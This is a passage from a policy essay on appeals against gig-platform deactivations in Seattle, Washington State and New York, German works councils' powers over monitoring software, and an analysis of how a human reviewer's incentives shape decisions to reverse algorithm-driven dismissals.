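About 80 per cent of the drivers whom Drivers Union helped under Seattle's scheme got their accounts back, according to *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023), a University of Washington study of 1,420 cases. This is the best-known figure on such appeals. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) gives the study's main results. The university and a think tank paid for the study, and Drivers Union helped the researchers reach drivers.

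The later totals come from organizations that represent drivers. Drivers Union gave its figures to Rao and colleagues in late 2024, and its partner union, Teamsters Local 117, published newer ones in *Drivers Union celebrates fairness for Uber & Lyft drivers* (2025).

| Source | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers Union | July to December 2021 | 479 drivers represented, 140 reactivated |
| Schwartz and colleagues | July 2021 to January 2023 | about 80% of assisted drivers reactivated |
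| Rao and colleagues | from 2021 to late 2024 | over 1,400 drivers reactivated, about $3.5 million paid |
| Teamsters Local 117 | announced in October 2025 | nearly 2,000 drivers reactivated, over $11.5 million paid |

Cases took months, so many of the 479 were probably still open at the end of the year. That would explain why the first two rows look inconsistent, since 140 out of 479 is only 29 per cent. The Teamsters list their figures among the past year's victories, though the number of drivers looks more like a running total. Their $11.5 million also includes compensation for other breaches of labour law.

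Rao and colleagues' evidence covers only drivers whom Drivers Union helped, so they go too far when they write at one point that platforms overturn 80 per cent of deactivations on appeal. Suppose 1,000 drivers lose their accounts, 100 of them get help, and 80 of those get them back. The success rate with help is 80 per cent, but only 8 per cent of all the deactivations are known to have been reversed. The other 900 drivers might have had hopeless cases, or might never have heard of the scheme.

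A reactivation does not prove that the company was wrong. More than half of the cases in the University of Washington study concerned what the researchers called minor issues, such as an expired licence or a scan sent in place of an original document. A driver who renews his licence gets his account back even if the company was right to block it. His representative's help with the paperwork is useful, but such reactivations are weak evidence about the quality of the company's decisions.

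It is also unclear how much difference representation makes. To measure it, researchers would need to compare these drivers with similar drivers who appealed alone. The Gambian couple's case comes closest to such a comparison, because the company rejected their explanation when they gave it themselves but accepted it from a representative. Lyft complained that the study looked only at cases handled by the Seattle center and ignored the other ways to request a review. The criticism is fair, but Lyft and Uber hold the records of those other reviews. Results from the neutral panel alone would be no better a guide, since the weakest and the strongest cases may both settle before reaching it.

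The study also found that companies deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but more of the drivers of colour got their accounts back. The researchers concluded that companies were deactivating drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved. This is plausible, but the same pattern would also appear if immigrant drivers gained more from a representative who spoke their language.

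### 111 days without an account

Among the drivers who got their accounts back, the median suspension was 111 days. In a survey of 134 drivers for the same study, 87 per cent relied on their ride-hailing income for basic needs. Some could work for a competitor while suspended. Anwar Abdella, whose Uber account was deactivated in September 2022, kept driving for Lyft, but told Yoon-Hendricks there was so little business that it was like working part-time. With Drivers Union's help, he got a response from Uber the following March, and Uber took about ten months in all to reactivate his account.

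HB 2076 should make appeals faster, but it doesn't suspend the deactivation in the meantime. If Uber uses its full two weeks to provide information and the informal stage lasts 30 days, a driver will go 44 days without the app before the formal stage begins.

A driver who wins can recover lost earnings. Drivers Union adds up what the driver earned in the 12 weeks before the deactivation, divides by 84 days and multiplies by the length of the suspension. A driver who had earned $8,400 in those 12 weeks and then lost 111 days would claim

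$8,400 ÷ 84 × 111 = $11,100,

plus interest at 12 per cent. In practice, the $3.5 million in Rao and colleagues' study works out at $2,500 for each reactivated driver, or 25 days' pay at that rate. Some of these drivers were probably out of work only briefly, and others may have received nothing. But a driver who is behind on his car payments also has a strong reason to accept his account back now and give up most of the money, while the company can afford to wait.

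The calculation used to cause delay because representatives had to photograph 12 weeks of earnings on drivers' phones and type the numbers into a spreadsheet. Drivers locked out of the app sometimes had no earnings records to photograph. Rao and colleagues' software cut the time to produce a report from two or three hours to about two minutes. Since July 2026, companies have also had to let drivers download two years of trip records within three working days of a request.

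### When a passenger complains

A reviewer can check whether a driver's licence is valid, but there may be no other witness to what happened in a car at night. Abdella said that two drunk passengers attacked him after he stopped to let one of them be sick. He drove off, and they called the police, who found that he was not at fault, but Uber had already deactivated him. If a passenger made the same complaint today and alleged assault, Uber could argue that HB 2076 gives the driver no right to appeal.

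Mistakes can also harm both passengers and drivers. A dangerous driver who is reinstated may hurt the next passenger, but if the company believes every complaint, passengers can end a driver's career with a lie, perhaps to get a refund. Many of the 16 drivers in the study's focus groups said they had been deactivated over complaints that were invented, retaliatory or racist, though the passengers' accounts are missing.

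About 44 per cent of the cases in the study concerned the safety of passengers or vehicles. Suppose every one of the other 56 per cent ended in reactivation. To reach 80 per cent overall, the share of safety cases that ended the same way would still have to be

(0.80 − 0.56) ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.55.

So more than half of the safety cases probably ended in reactivation too, if both percentages cover the same group of drivers. But the safety category is broad and includes some drivers who lost their accounts after another driver hit them.

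Uber told Yoon-Hendricks that humans control its "rigorous evaluation process". Uber and Lyft argue that outside appeals force them to keep dangerous drivers, including some accused of sexual misconduct. In Drivers Union's 2021 figures, 3.2 per cent of cases involved an allegation of serious sexual or violent misconduct, and 86 per cent involved no allegation of serious misconduct. Washington's law addresses the companies' objection by excluding the most serious allegations from the panel's review, which protects passengers but leaves any driver falsely accused of such conduct without an appeal to the panel. The exclusions may have been one of the concessions made to win the companies' support.

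Privacy is a better reason to limit what a driver sees than to refuse an appeal. A passenger who reports harassment may fear that the driver will come looking for her, and he knows where she lives if he drove her home. The company can remove her name and address from the file, but he usually needs the date and substance of the complaint to answer it, and these may be enough to identify her. The company could show such details only to his representative, who could then question him about the trip, although this makes it harder for him to direct his own defence. In 2021, according to Drivers Union, companies often gave no reason more specific than a "violation of community guidelines", which protects the passenger but doesn't tell the driver what he is accused of.

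### Seattle's ordinance for delivery workers

Seattle's newer ordinance, which took effect in January 2025, covers delivery workers and other app-based workers, but not ride-hailing drivers. Its campaigners described it as giving workers "human review", according to the law firm Emery Reddy's page *Deactivation Protections in Seattle* (2023). However, the worker brings the challenge to the company, and the ordinance does not send unresolved cases to a panel like Washington's.

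It does restrict the decision itself. A company must have a written deactivation policy that is reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. Before most deactivations it must investigate and give notice, and it must let the worker see the records that support its decision. The penalty must be proportionate to the offence and take account of the worker's history. If a worker is accused of "egregious misconduct", such as endangering or harassing a customer, the company can deactivate them at once but must normally finish its investigation within 14 days. This seems a fairer way to treat serious accusations than Washington's, since it lets the company remove a possibly dangerous worker immediately without assuming the accusation is true.

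The ordinance also forbids deactivations based "solely" on average customer ratings. As in Article 22 of the GDPR, that word leaves room for evasion. In *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit observed that a company may rely on ratings if it also reviews the comments that come with them. A company could presumably have someone skim the comments and then decide based on the ratings.

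Uber objected that the law made it keep unsafe or unreliable couriers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Instacart Fail to Block Seattle Courier Deactivation Rules* (2025). It has a point about driving records, because the ordinance generally bars deactivations based on them except for egregious misconduct, and collisions count as egregious only if the worker caused more than three in three years. A company therefore appears unable to remove a courier just because her record shows three collisions in that period.

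In court, Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart mainly argued that Seattle was violating their freedom of speech by dictating what their deactivation policies said. On 4 March 2026 the appeals court refused to block the ordinance. The majority held that the ordinance regulates how companies deactivate workers and that any effect on speech is incidental. One judge dissented in part because he thought that making a company write and publish such a policy compels speech. The companies asked the court to reconsider, and Seattle was opposing their request in June (Morse, 2026, *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*).

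Seattle's Office of Labor Standards already enforces the procedural rules, but it can't enforce the ban on unwarranted deactivations until June 2027. Until then, workers have to sue to rely on the ban. The office reports in *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* that 249 workers had asked for information since January 2025, that it had helped more than 30 get their accounts back, and that it had made companies repeat the process more than 20 times. These figures don't give a success rate, because many of those who asked may not have lost an account. A company that repeats the process properly can also still reach the same decision.

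### New York's blocked law

New York's first appeals arrangement came from a private agreement in 2016 between Uber and the Machinists union to set up the Independent Drivers Guild. The guild could help deactivated drivers take their cases to an appeals panel. Uber contributed to the guild's funding, which Washington's law would not allow.

The city council went much further in Local Law 52, passed over the mayor's veto in January 2026. PoliticsNY's *Uber, Lyft drivers celebrate as City Council overrides Adams' veto* (2026) reports that 46 of the 51 members voted for it. Ride-hailing companies would need just cause or a genuine economic reason to deactivate a driver, and would generally have to give 14 days' notice. They could still deactivate a driver immediately for fraud, account sharing or alleged egregious misconduct, according to the bill summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction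 276* (2024). Drivers could appeal to a city agency or sue.

The notice period would let most drivers keep earning while they prepared a defence, whereas HB 2076 does not. It would also leave a driver on the road for two weeks after the company had decided he was not good enough, unless his conduct was bad enough for an exception. The outgoing mayor, Eric Adams, objected that the law would create an expensive and unwieldy bureaucracy. Washington's fee suggests the cost per trip can be small, though New York's law would have a public agency decide appeals.

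A week before the law was due to take effect on 28 July, a federal judge, Gregory Woods, blocked it while the companies' lawsuits continue, as Wiessner (2026) reports in *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing*. Woods relied on the US Constitution's limits on how far a city can interfere with existing contracts, not on freedom of speech, the argument that had failed in Seattle. He thought the companies would probably show that the law interfered severely with their contracts for the benefit of a "narrow class of drivers". It could even have made them take back drivers they had deactivated since 2019 without the required notice.

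Uber has said that it permanently deactivated fewer than 2 per cent of its New York drivers in half a year, according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*. If the law helps only those drivers, the class is indeed narrow. But Shekar Krishnan, the councillor who wrote the law, argued that almost 100,000 drivers live with the fear of an unfair deactivation, according to Documented's *City Council Passes New Taxi Worker, Security Worker, and Street Vendor Safeguards* (2026). On that view, the law benefits a driver who refuses a passenger's dangerous request even if he is never deactivated. Unions have asked the federal appeals court to lift the block on the law, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*.

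The council also took up a bill that would require companies to give delivery workers a reason for any deactivation, 120 days' notice before a permanent one, and a right of appeal, according to CBS News' *New York City Council expected to pass bill offering protections*. Uber said at the time that it was "not opposed". By November 2026, Uber, Instacart and Amazon were suing the city over its law on deactivating delivery workers, as Lebowitz (2026) reports in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*.

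## Works councils and collective agreements: a say before the system decides

Washington's HB 2076 lets a driver's representative dispute a deactivation, but gives the representative no say in the software that flagged the driver. In Germany, a works council, which a workplace's employees elect to represent them to the employer, can negotiate over monitoring software before the employer switches it on. The Federal Ministry of Justice's *Works Constitution Act* (2001), an official English translation of the law as amended up to 2022, sets out the councils' powers, some of which can stop an employer's plan and others only delay it.

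### Software that could monitor employees

Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Act gives the council a right of co-determination over the introduction and later use of "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Co-determination means that the employer needs the council's agreement, or a decision that replaces it.

Germany's Federal Labour Court has made this right broader than its wording. *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021), from the law firm Noerr, explains that the right covers any device suitable for monitoring, even if the employer wants it for something else. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, estimates that 80 per cent of IT applications can reveal something about their users' performance or behaviour. In 2018 the court applied the rule to an attendance record in Excel. An employer that scores its staff with a spreadsheet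 formula may fall outside the EU's AI Act, but it still has to negotiate with its works council.

The rule does not cover all AI, however. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The company could not see what they did there, so it was not monitoring them.

According to Noerr, the Federal Labour Court considers this a right of defence. If an employer decides to record working time electronically, for example, the council has a say in how it does so. On this view, the council cannot use section 87(1) no. 6 to make a reluctant employer buy fairer software. But it can withhold its agreement to a proposed system until the employer changes it. It might insist that scanners record their own faults, or that managers never discipline workers for idle minutes.

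A council can go to court if the employer ignores it. The International Organisation of Employers' *Germany labour court decision on video surveillance for distance monitoring during COVID-19* describes a company that used camera images to check whether employees were keeping a safe distance. It sent the files abroad and anonymised them there. The court found that the company had violated the council's right of co-determination, even though the cameras served a health purpose.

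### How a neutral chair settles a deadlock

If the employer and the council cannot agree, either can take the matter to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and both must agree on an independent chair. If they can't, the labour court appoints one. In June 2020, for instance, the Hamburg labour court appointed a judge to chair a committee on a works agreement about Softgarden, a program for managing job applications (Arbeitsgericht Hamburg, *5 BV 6/20*, 2020).

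The chair does not take part in the first vote. If that vote is tied, the members must discuss the matter again, and the chair joins the second vote and can break the tie. The committee must take account of the interests of both the business and the employees, and its decision replaces the agreement the two sides failed to reach. Neither side can block a decision by staying away, because the chair and the remaining members can decide without it.

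So the council can block the software temporarily but not permanently. The delay gives it bargaining power, since the employer cannot lawfully use the system in the meantime and must pay for the committee. Luther, a commercial law firm, complains that some councils are fundamentally obstructive and use co-determination for its own sake. Because the rule is broad enough to cover a spreadsheet, a council could certainly hold up harmless software to win something unrelated. The committee limits this risk, because a chair who sees no real danger to employees can vote with the employer.

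Any agreement the two sides reach on monitoring, or any decision the committee makes for them, becomes a works agreement. It binds the employer directly, and an employee can't sign away her rights under it without the council's consent. On matters the committee can decide, its terms continue to apply after it expires, until a new agreement replaces them. This gives the employer less reason to wait for an inconvenient agreement to run out.

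### Whether a council can understand the software

A council of warehouse workers may not know what to ask about a performance score. The Act lets councils call in experts when they need them, after agreeing the details with the employer. For most subjects the employer can dispute that an expert is necessary, but section 80(3) deems one necessary when a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The two sides may still argue about whom to appoint and how much to spend.

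Lack of knowledge was a problem long before AI. Eurofound's *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance*, an old report on Austria, found that councils and employees made limited use of surveillance laws there, often because they lacked expertise. An expert can tell a council what a score measures and where it is likely to go wrong. But the council first has to realise that a new feature in its employer's office software is worth asking about. The special rule in section 80(3) also doesn't help if the software isn't AI.

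### What the council can block

The council's power depends on what the employer wants to do.

| Employer's plan | The council's power | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Use software that can monitor employees | withhold agreement | the conciliation committee decides |
| Set general criteria for assessing employees | withhold agreement | the conciliation committee decides |
| Set guidelines for selecting employees to dismiss | withhold agreement | the conciliation committee decides |
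| Use AI in work processes, without monitoring | receive information and give its views | the employer decides |
| Hire or transfer someone | refuse consent on listed grounds | a labour court decides |
| Dismiss an employee | object | the employer can dismiss, and the employee can sue |

The second and third rows matter most to a worker whose low score leads to a warning and then a dismissal, because a German works council can contest the criteria behind the score before the employer applies them. Its powers over selection guidelines also apply when AI helps write them.

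The council's right in the fourth row is much weaker. The employer must tell the council about its plans to use AI early enough for the council's suggestions to influence them, but it can hear those suggestions and still carry out its original plans.

A council can also take up an individual employee's complaint. If it considers the complaint justified and the employer does not, it can take the dispute to the conciliation committee, whose decision is binding. This lets an employee challenge a bad rating or an unfair rota before a body whose chair doesn't work for the employer. The committee can't make a binding decision on a complaint about a legal entitlement, which is a matter for the courts. A demand to remove an unjustified formal warning probably falls under this exception.

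### The hearing before every dismissal

Under section 102, the employer must consult the council before every dismissal and tell it the reasons. A dismissal without this consultation is void, however good the reasons were.

Suppose the worker whose broken scanner recorded a 50-minute gap worked in a German warehouse. The works council would have a week to object to her dismissal, or three days if the employer wanted to dismiss her without notice. It would have to hear her side if that seemed necessary, so before losing her job she could explain the scanner fault to representatives she and her colleagues had elected. The EU's Platform Work Directive and California's SB 947 don't require anyone to hear her at that stage.

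The number of cases should be manageable. Even at the dismissal rate of Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, a German warehouse with 3,000 employees would dismiss only five or six people a week for inefficiency, and its council would have 21 members to talk to those workers. But if the council does not respond by the deadline, the law treats that as consent.

An objection does not prevent the dismissal either. It can keep the worker in her job for longer, but only if the employer is dismissing her with notice and the council objects on one of five grounds:

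- the employer did not take enough account of social factors when it chose whom to dismiss,
- the dismissal breaks an agreed selection guideline,
- she could do another job in the company,
- she could stay after reasonable retraining,
- she could stay on different terms that she has accepted.

If she then sues for unfair dismissal and asks to stay on, the employer must keep employing her until the courts have finally decided. The employer can ask a court to lift this duty, for example because the objection is clearly unfounded. A case can take many months, so she is far better off than someone waiting at home for a platform to answer a request for review.

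None of the five grounds covers a factual mistake by the employer. The council can tell the manager that the scanner was broken, and a sensible manager would reconsider. But if he refuses, she may have to leave when her notice ends and prove her case in court. The second ground could help if the council had negotiated a guideline against using idle time, but such guidelines normally apply to redundancies, when the employer must choose among several employees.

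Section 102(6) offers a stronger solution by letting the employer and the council agree that every dismissal needs the council's approval and that the conciliation committee will settle disputes. The council could then block a dismissal based on a faulty score. However, the council can't force the employer to make such an agreement.

Earlier agreements about software also have limits in court. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court considered the case of a foundry worker whose employer accused him of leaving before a shift and claiming pay for it. The evidence included video from the factory gate, and he relied on a works agreement that restricted its use. The court held that an employer and a council cannot agree to keep evidence out of court. It added that judges may generally consider footage of deliberate misconduct from an openly placed camera, even if the surveillance did not fully comply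 with data protection law. A council can therefore win a promise that managers won't use certain data for discipline, but a court may still consider that data in a dismissal case.

### Amazon's warehouse in Winsen

Works councils sometimes support monitoring. At Amazon's warehouse in Winsen, near Hamburg, the council supported it, but Lower Saxony's data protection authority objected.

The law firm Heuking's *Unlimited Monitoring of Employees?!* (2023) describes an Amazon site with 1,700 to 2,200 workers, depending on the season, that sends out about 153 packages a minute. Employees there record each step of their work with handheld scanners, and software links the steps to the individual. Amazon allowed around four hours between a customer's order and the package's handover to a carrier. It used the scanner data to move people to where work was piling up, to see who needed training, and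 as a basis for feedback and personnel decisions.

In 2020 Lower Saxony's data protection authority prohibited Amazon from collecting data on the quantity and quality of each employee's work continuously and minute by minute. It also banned Amazon from creating profiles from the data and from using them in feedback talks and process analysis. In *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen* (LfD Niedersachsen, 2023), the authority's head, Barbara Thiel, argued that the constant pressure to adapt and perform outweighed the company's economic interests.

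Amazon sued, and the administrative court in Hanover held part of its hearing in the warehouse. The court overturned the ban on 9 February 2023. It accepted that Amazon needed the data in real time to move workers before goods backed up. It also accepted that training and feedback required data on individuals, since managers could not tell from team figures who needed help. The court found no equally effective method that was less intrusive.

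The court then considered how much the monitoring intruded on employees. DFN (2023), the legal newsletter of Germany's research network, summarises the court's reasons. Amazon collected the data openly. The scanners recorded work steps but not conversations or physical movements, so the court thought they affected employees' working lives and not their privacy. It did not find the pressure on employees unreasonable, because Amazon also took account of other abilities and personal qualities in personnel decisions. Some employees testified that the scanners were no great burden and that they valued objective feedback and fair decisions.

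The argument about moving staff is strong, but it justifies only one of the uses. A manager clearing a backlog in the next ten minutes needs to know who is working where, but does not need to keep each person's performance data for three months or their feedback history for up to a year. The court had other reasons for allowing both, but they were weaker because feedback can be given later.

Like Uber's account of its fraud team, the assurance that the data is only one factor in personnel decisions needs supporting figures, such as how many employees with poor results managers had kept or promoted for other reasons. The employees' testimony also needs some caution, because people may hesitate to criticise their employer in its own lawsuit. But dismissing it would be patronising. As DFN points out, the dispute was between Amazon and a regulator, and the employees apparently did not feel that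 Amazon had violated their rights.

The works council's current and former chairs also testified and, according to Heuking, said it was clear to every employee that the work required the tracking data. Their support suggests that the workforce's elected representatives found some form of monitoring acceptable. It is harder to judge whether they spoke for most employees. The left-wing labour newspaper express (2022) reports that ten lists of candidates had competed for the council's 17 seats, and argues that Amazon wants many lists because a divided council is weaker. The number of lists may equally reflect real disagreement among employees, but a council with so many factions may well find it hard to bargain over software.

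However, the council refused its consent when Amazon wanted to dismiss a council chair without notice. Section 103 requires this consent for the dismissal of council members so that an employer cannot easily get rid of its critics. A labour court can overrule the refusal, and the one in Lüneburg did so at first instance in April 2023, according to the law journal Betriebs-Berater (2023). The protection is still stronger than the one for platforms' overseers under the EU directive, because the employer has to persuade a court before the dismissal rather than after.

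The data protection authority appealed against the Hanover judgment, and in June 2023 the case was before the higher administrative court in Lüneburg. Heuking called the first court's standard "extremely generous" and warned other employers not to assume that the ruling covered them, because it depended heavily on Amazon's logistics.

The Hanover court could only decide whether the authority's ban was lawful. A works agreement can be more precise, for instance by allowing managers to use live data to move people but not to discipline them. A recent German court settlement similarly bars an employer from using vehicle-monitoring software to monitor drivers' performance or behaviour until it has concluded a works agreement with its works council. The employer must also inform the council before taking any disciplinary or other employment measure based on the data. The settlement provides for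 monthly meetings about the software from June 2026, so the council can raise problems that appear only once people are using it.

### Agreements that promise a human

These powers don't help employees in a workplace without a council. The Act provides for councils in workplaces with five or more permanent employees, but the employees have to set one up, and most eligible workplaces in Germany don't have one. Collective agreements between unions and employers can fill part of the gap, because an agreement for a whole industry may cover firms where nobody has organised. But Cazes of the OECD notes that union membership and collective agreement coverage have fallen in many of its member countries.

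The widest agreement is the European Framework Agreement on Digitalisation, which the ETUC and the main European employers' federations, including BusinessEurope, signed in June 2020. It says AI systems should follow the "human in control" principle. When an employer uses AI for recruitment, evaluation, promotion or dismissal, it should inform workers, and an affected worker can make a "request for human intervention", contest the decision, or both. It also mentions testing the AI's results, which goes further than having someone reread the file.

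But the text doesn't say who should intervene, how quickly, or with what power to change the result. It also doesn't directly bind individual employers. The signatories left their national members to implement it over three years, in whatever way suited each country. Its "human in control" is closer to a right of review than to Muller's idea that people should decide whether to use a system at all.

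Spain's 2021 collective agreement for banks turned a similar promise into a right for employees not to be subject to decisions based "única y exclusivamente" (solely and exclusively) on automated variables, except where the law allows it. If they disagree with a decision based only on algorithms, they can ask "las personas designadas a tal efecto por la Empresa" (the people the company has designated for this purpose) to intervene. Unlike the European text, the agreement specifies who reviews the decision, but the employer chooses that person. The word "solely" also leaves the same room for dispute as it does in Article 22 of the GDPR.

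The American parcel company UPS and the Teamsters union instead agreed on a rule about evidence. Their national agreement says that UPS cannot dismiss an employee based solely on information from GPS or a successor system, unless the employee was dishonest. For other offences that would justify dismissal, the company must confirm the violation "by direct observation or other corroborating evidence". A supervisor could not meet this requirement by checking that the GPS report matched the GPS log. The rule therefore excludes the kind of check that SB 947 permits, and would be a good model for a Californian union that wanted to replace the law with its own agreement.

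The exception for dishonesty is a serious weakness. A driver whom UPS accuses of trying to cheat the company might not get the extra check given to one who lingers at a stop by mistake, even though a false accusation of cheating does more harm. The union can challenge a dismissal through the agreement's grievance procedure, in which the company does not make the final decision.

In Spain, the food delivery company Just Eat and the country's two largest unions agreed in December 2021 to set up a joint committee on algorithms. Spanish law already required companies to tell workers' representatives about the parameters and rules of software that affects working conditions. The committee gives them a regular place to ask what the information means. It is better suited than an individual reviewer to notice when a rule treats a whole group of couriers badly. But a committee that can only receive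 information and ask questions has less power than a German works council, which can keep monitoring software switched off by refusing consent.

### Testing consultation in three German firms

Employers might reasonably worry that more bargaining will make software less productive. Milanez, in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested this for the OECD in three German manufacturing firms, where workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system. Changing the system's design affected productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed which design they wanted.

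After discussing a simulation, the participants agreed on a design that improved job quality and, in their view, preserved the firm's productivity gains. This is good evidence that the two aims need not conflict, and that people with different interests can compromise when they can see what each option does. Consultation often starts after the employer has paid for the software and is reluctant to change it. Discussing a simulation avoids this problem.

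The result on productivity is less certain than it sounds because it rests on the participants' judgment that the gains would survive. An agreement in an experiment doesn't show what happens after a year of night shifts, staff shortages and software updates. All three firms were also in Germany, where managers have a reason to take a works council's views seriously because it can delay a system. The same discussion might go differently in a country where the employer can end it at any time.

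Larger surveys also link consultation to better outcomes, but can't show that it causes them. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, an OECD study of manufacturing and finance in seven countries, found that workers tended to report better outcomes from AI where employers consulted them. Consultation may have improved the outcomes, or employers who already treated their staff well may have been more likely to consult them.

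## Whom the reviewer acts for

A dismissed worker's file could go to a manager, a union representative, or an arbitrator both sides accept. All three might read the same scanner log and phone the same witness, and still disagree about whether to give her the job back. The evidence often leaves room for doubt, and they may give different weight to the two possible mistakes, dismissing an honest worker and keeping a dishonest one.

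Most laws on human review let the employer supply the reviewer. That doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer acts for the employer, since judges sometimes rule against the state that pays them. An outside reviewer may still favor the employer in the hope of being sent more cases. The outcome of a review depends on whose losses the reviewer takes into account.

### The same file, two results

Suppose a wrongful dismissal costs the worker $30,000 in lost income and her employer $5,000 to replace her. Keeping someone who deserved dismissal costs the employer $10,000. These figures are invented. The reviewer has read the file and puts the probability that the dismissal is a mistake at *p*.

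If he upholds the dismissal, the employer's expected loss is *p* × 5,000. If he reverses it, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × 10,000, because the worker may have deserved to go. A reviewer who counts only the employer's costs therefore reverses when

*p* × 5,000 > (1 − *p*) × 10,000,

which simplifies to *p* > 10,000 ÷ 15,000, or about 67 per cent. If he counts the worker's loss too, a wrongful dismissal costs 35,000, and he reverses when *p* > 10,000 ÷ 45,000, or about 22 per cent. In general, if *D* is the cost of a wrongful dismissal and *K* the cost of wrongly keeping someone, the threshold is *K* ÷ (*K* + *D*).

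| Whose losses the reviewer counts | Cost of a wrongful dismissal | Cost of wrongly keeping someone | Reverses when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer's | $5,000 | $10,000 | 67% |
| The employer's and the worker's | $35,000 | $10,000 | 22% |
| The worker's | $30,000 | $0 | 0% |

If a worker's file suggests a 40 per cent chance of error, she loses her job under the reviewer in the first row and keeps it under the reviewer in the second. Both have read the evidence correctly, so more training or a clearer screen would not make them agree.

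They also need different amounts of evidence to change their minds. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 dismissal flags were wrong, so a reviewer who knows nothing else about a case starts with a 10 per cent chance that the flag is wrong. A colleague then confirms that the worker's scanner was broken. To raise that chance to the 67 per cent the first reviewer needs, this testimony would have to be 18 times as likely if the flag was wrong as if it was right. To raise it to the 22 per cent the second needs, it would have to be only about 2.6 times as likely. A colleague's word might well persuade the second reviewer but not the first.

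The law can narrow the gap without changing the reviewer. If employers had to compensate every wrongly dismissed worker in full, a reviewer who cared only about his employer's money would also use the 22 per cent threshold. If only one in three of those workers won full compensation, the employer's expected cost per wrongful dismissal would be $15,000 and the threshold 40 per cent. Small penalties have little effect; an extra $500 for each wrongful dismissal, the amount of the civil penalty in California's SB 947, would lower the threshold only from 67 to 65 per cent.

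### What the calculation leaves out

A reviewer also has his own career to consider. Suppose his manager hears about every cheat he reinstates but only one in ten of the honest workers he dismisses. If he weighs each mistake by his chance of being blamed for it, a wrongful dismissal counts for $500 instead of $5,000, and his threshold for reinstating a worker rises to 95 per cent, which is much harsher than his employer's interests require. Protecting reviewers from punishment for overrides would therefore help the company as well as the worker.

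Counting more people's losses doesn't always favour the worker. If the worker is a driver who may be dangerous, wrongly keeping him could cost passengers another $90,000. A reviewer who counts everyone's losses would then have a threshold of 100,000 ÷ 135,000, or 74 per cent, which is stricter than the employer's.

The calculation also includes a moral judgement, because it counts the worker's lost income only if the dismissal was a mistake, although a worker who cheated loses her income too. If the reviewer counted that loss, he would reverse every dismissal in the example, since $30,000 is more than the employer could lose by keeping her. Leaving it out assumes that she has no claim to the job. Most people would accept that about a thief, but perhaps not about someone who was slow because she was ill.

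A low threshold doesn't guarantee fairness either. Even the reviewer who counts both sides' losses upholds a dismissal when he sees a 20 per cent chance of error, so one in five workers with such files loses her job for something she didn't do. Many people would say that an employer should have to prove an accusation however the losses add up. A worker's claim to a hearing and to honest reasons doesn't depend on these totals either.

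### A manager as reviewer

The employer's own manager can give the worker her job back the same afternoon. He has the records, and he may know that scanners on the night shift often fail.

A less obvious advantage of review by management is that it keeps the employer accountable. In their proposals for regulating algorithmic management, Adams-Prassl and colleagues point out that employment law is built around decisions by human managers. Software makes it harder to tell who is responsible, and some of the responsibility shifts to the company that supplied it. They therefore propose that the human review be done by management. If a manager has to decide, the employer can't easily tell a court that the decision was somebody else's. If an outside reviewer decided instead, the employer would still have to obey a ruling against it, but it could defend a dismissal that the reviewer upheld as the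 reviewer's judgment.

But a manager may have less real power than this suggests. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) compares reviewers to social network content moderators, who see only the posts that software sends them and tick boxes that match the company's policies. They are responsible for decisions inside a structure that other people designed. A personnel officer who must follow fixed instructions is in much the same position.

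Defenders of review by managers could answer that a sensible employer considers more than the cost of a replacement. Unfair dismissals lead to lawsuits and make good staff leave, which raises the employer's cost of a wrongful dismissal and lowers the threshold. This is a fair answer for a firm that struggles to recruit, but a delivery platform with a queue of applicants loses almost nothing when it wrongly deactivates a courier. As the cost of a wrongful dismissal approaches zero, the threshold approaches 100 per cent. The workers who are easiest to replace therefore have the most to fear from a reviewer who counts only the employer's losses.

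### A representative as reviewer

Worker representatives have a reason to look for mistakes that an employer may overlook or tolerate. Adams-Prassl and colleagues give the example of a gender pay gap that builds up through many separate negotiations. The employer may not notice the gap, or may regret it but do nothing. A representative who can see everyone's pay and whose job includes watching for discrimination is likely to find it and press for a correction.

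Representatives can also draw on what their colleagues know. Tech Policy Press describes software that sent a driver down a blocked road, and software that gave a courier on a bicycle too little time for a steep climb. In both cases, asking a worker would have revealed the problem.

European unions have asked for a direct role. ETUC (2023) demanded that workers have the right to "check and revise algorithmic decisions" and that the law protect the rights of human decision-makers. An article in Social Europe argues that human-in-command oversight requires unions to share in governing the systems. It concedes that many shop stewards don't know which systems their companies use, but adds that managers often don't understand the systems either.

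Deciding individual cases is a more doubtful role for a representative. A representative who counted only the dismissed worker's losses would reverse every dismissal, as the last row of the table shows. An advocate, such as the organisation that argues drivers' appeals in Washington State, can properly consider only those losses, but a reviewer who did so would make the review pointless. Employers would never agree to such a review, and colleagues who had to work with a bully or a thief might not want it either.

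In practice, a union represents those colleagues too, so its representative would uphold some dismissals and thereby take part in management's decisions. The dismissed member would have lost her defender, and if she sued, the employer could point to the union's approval. The representative might also go easy on management in one case to keep its goodwill for the next. It is hard to see how she could do well at both arguing a member's case and judging it.

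Unions can avoid this conflict by negotiating the rules and leaving the verdicts to someone else. Hilfr, a Danish platform for home cleaning, has an agreement with the union 3F that requires it to explain decisions made by its algorithms. If it can't explain a decision, the decision is invalid, according to ETUC. A cleaner can benefit from this rule without anyone from the union voting on her case, but the rule doesn't help her if the company can explain an unfair decision.

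### An outsider as reviewer

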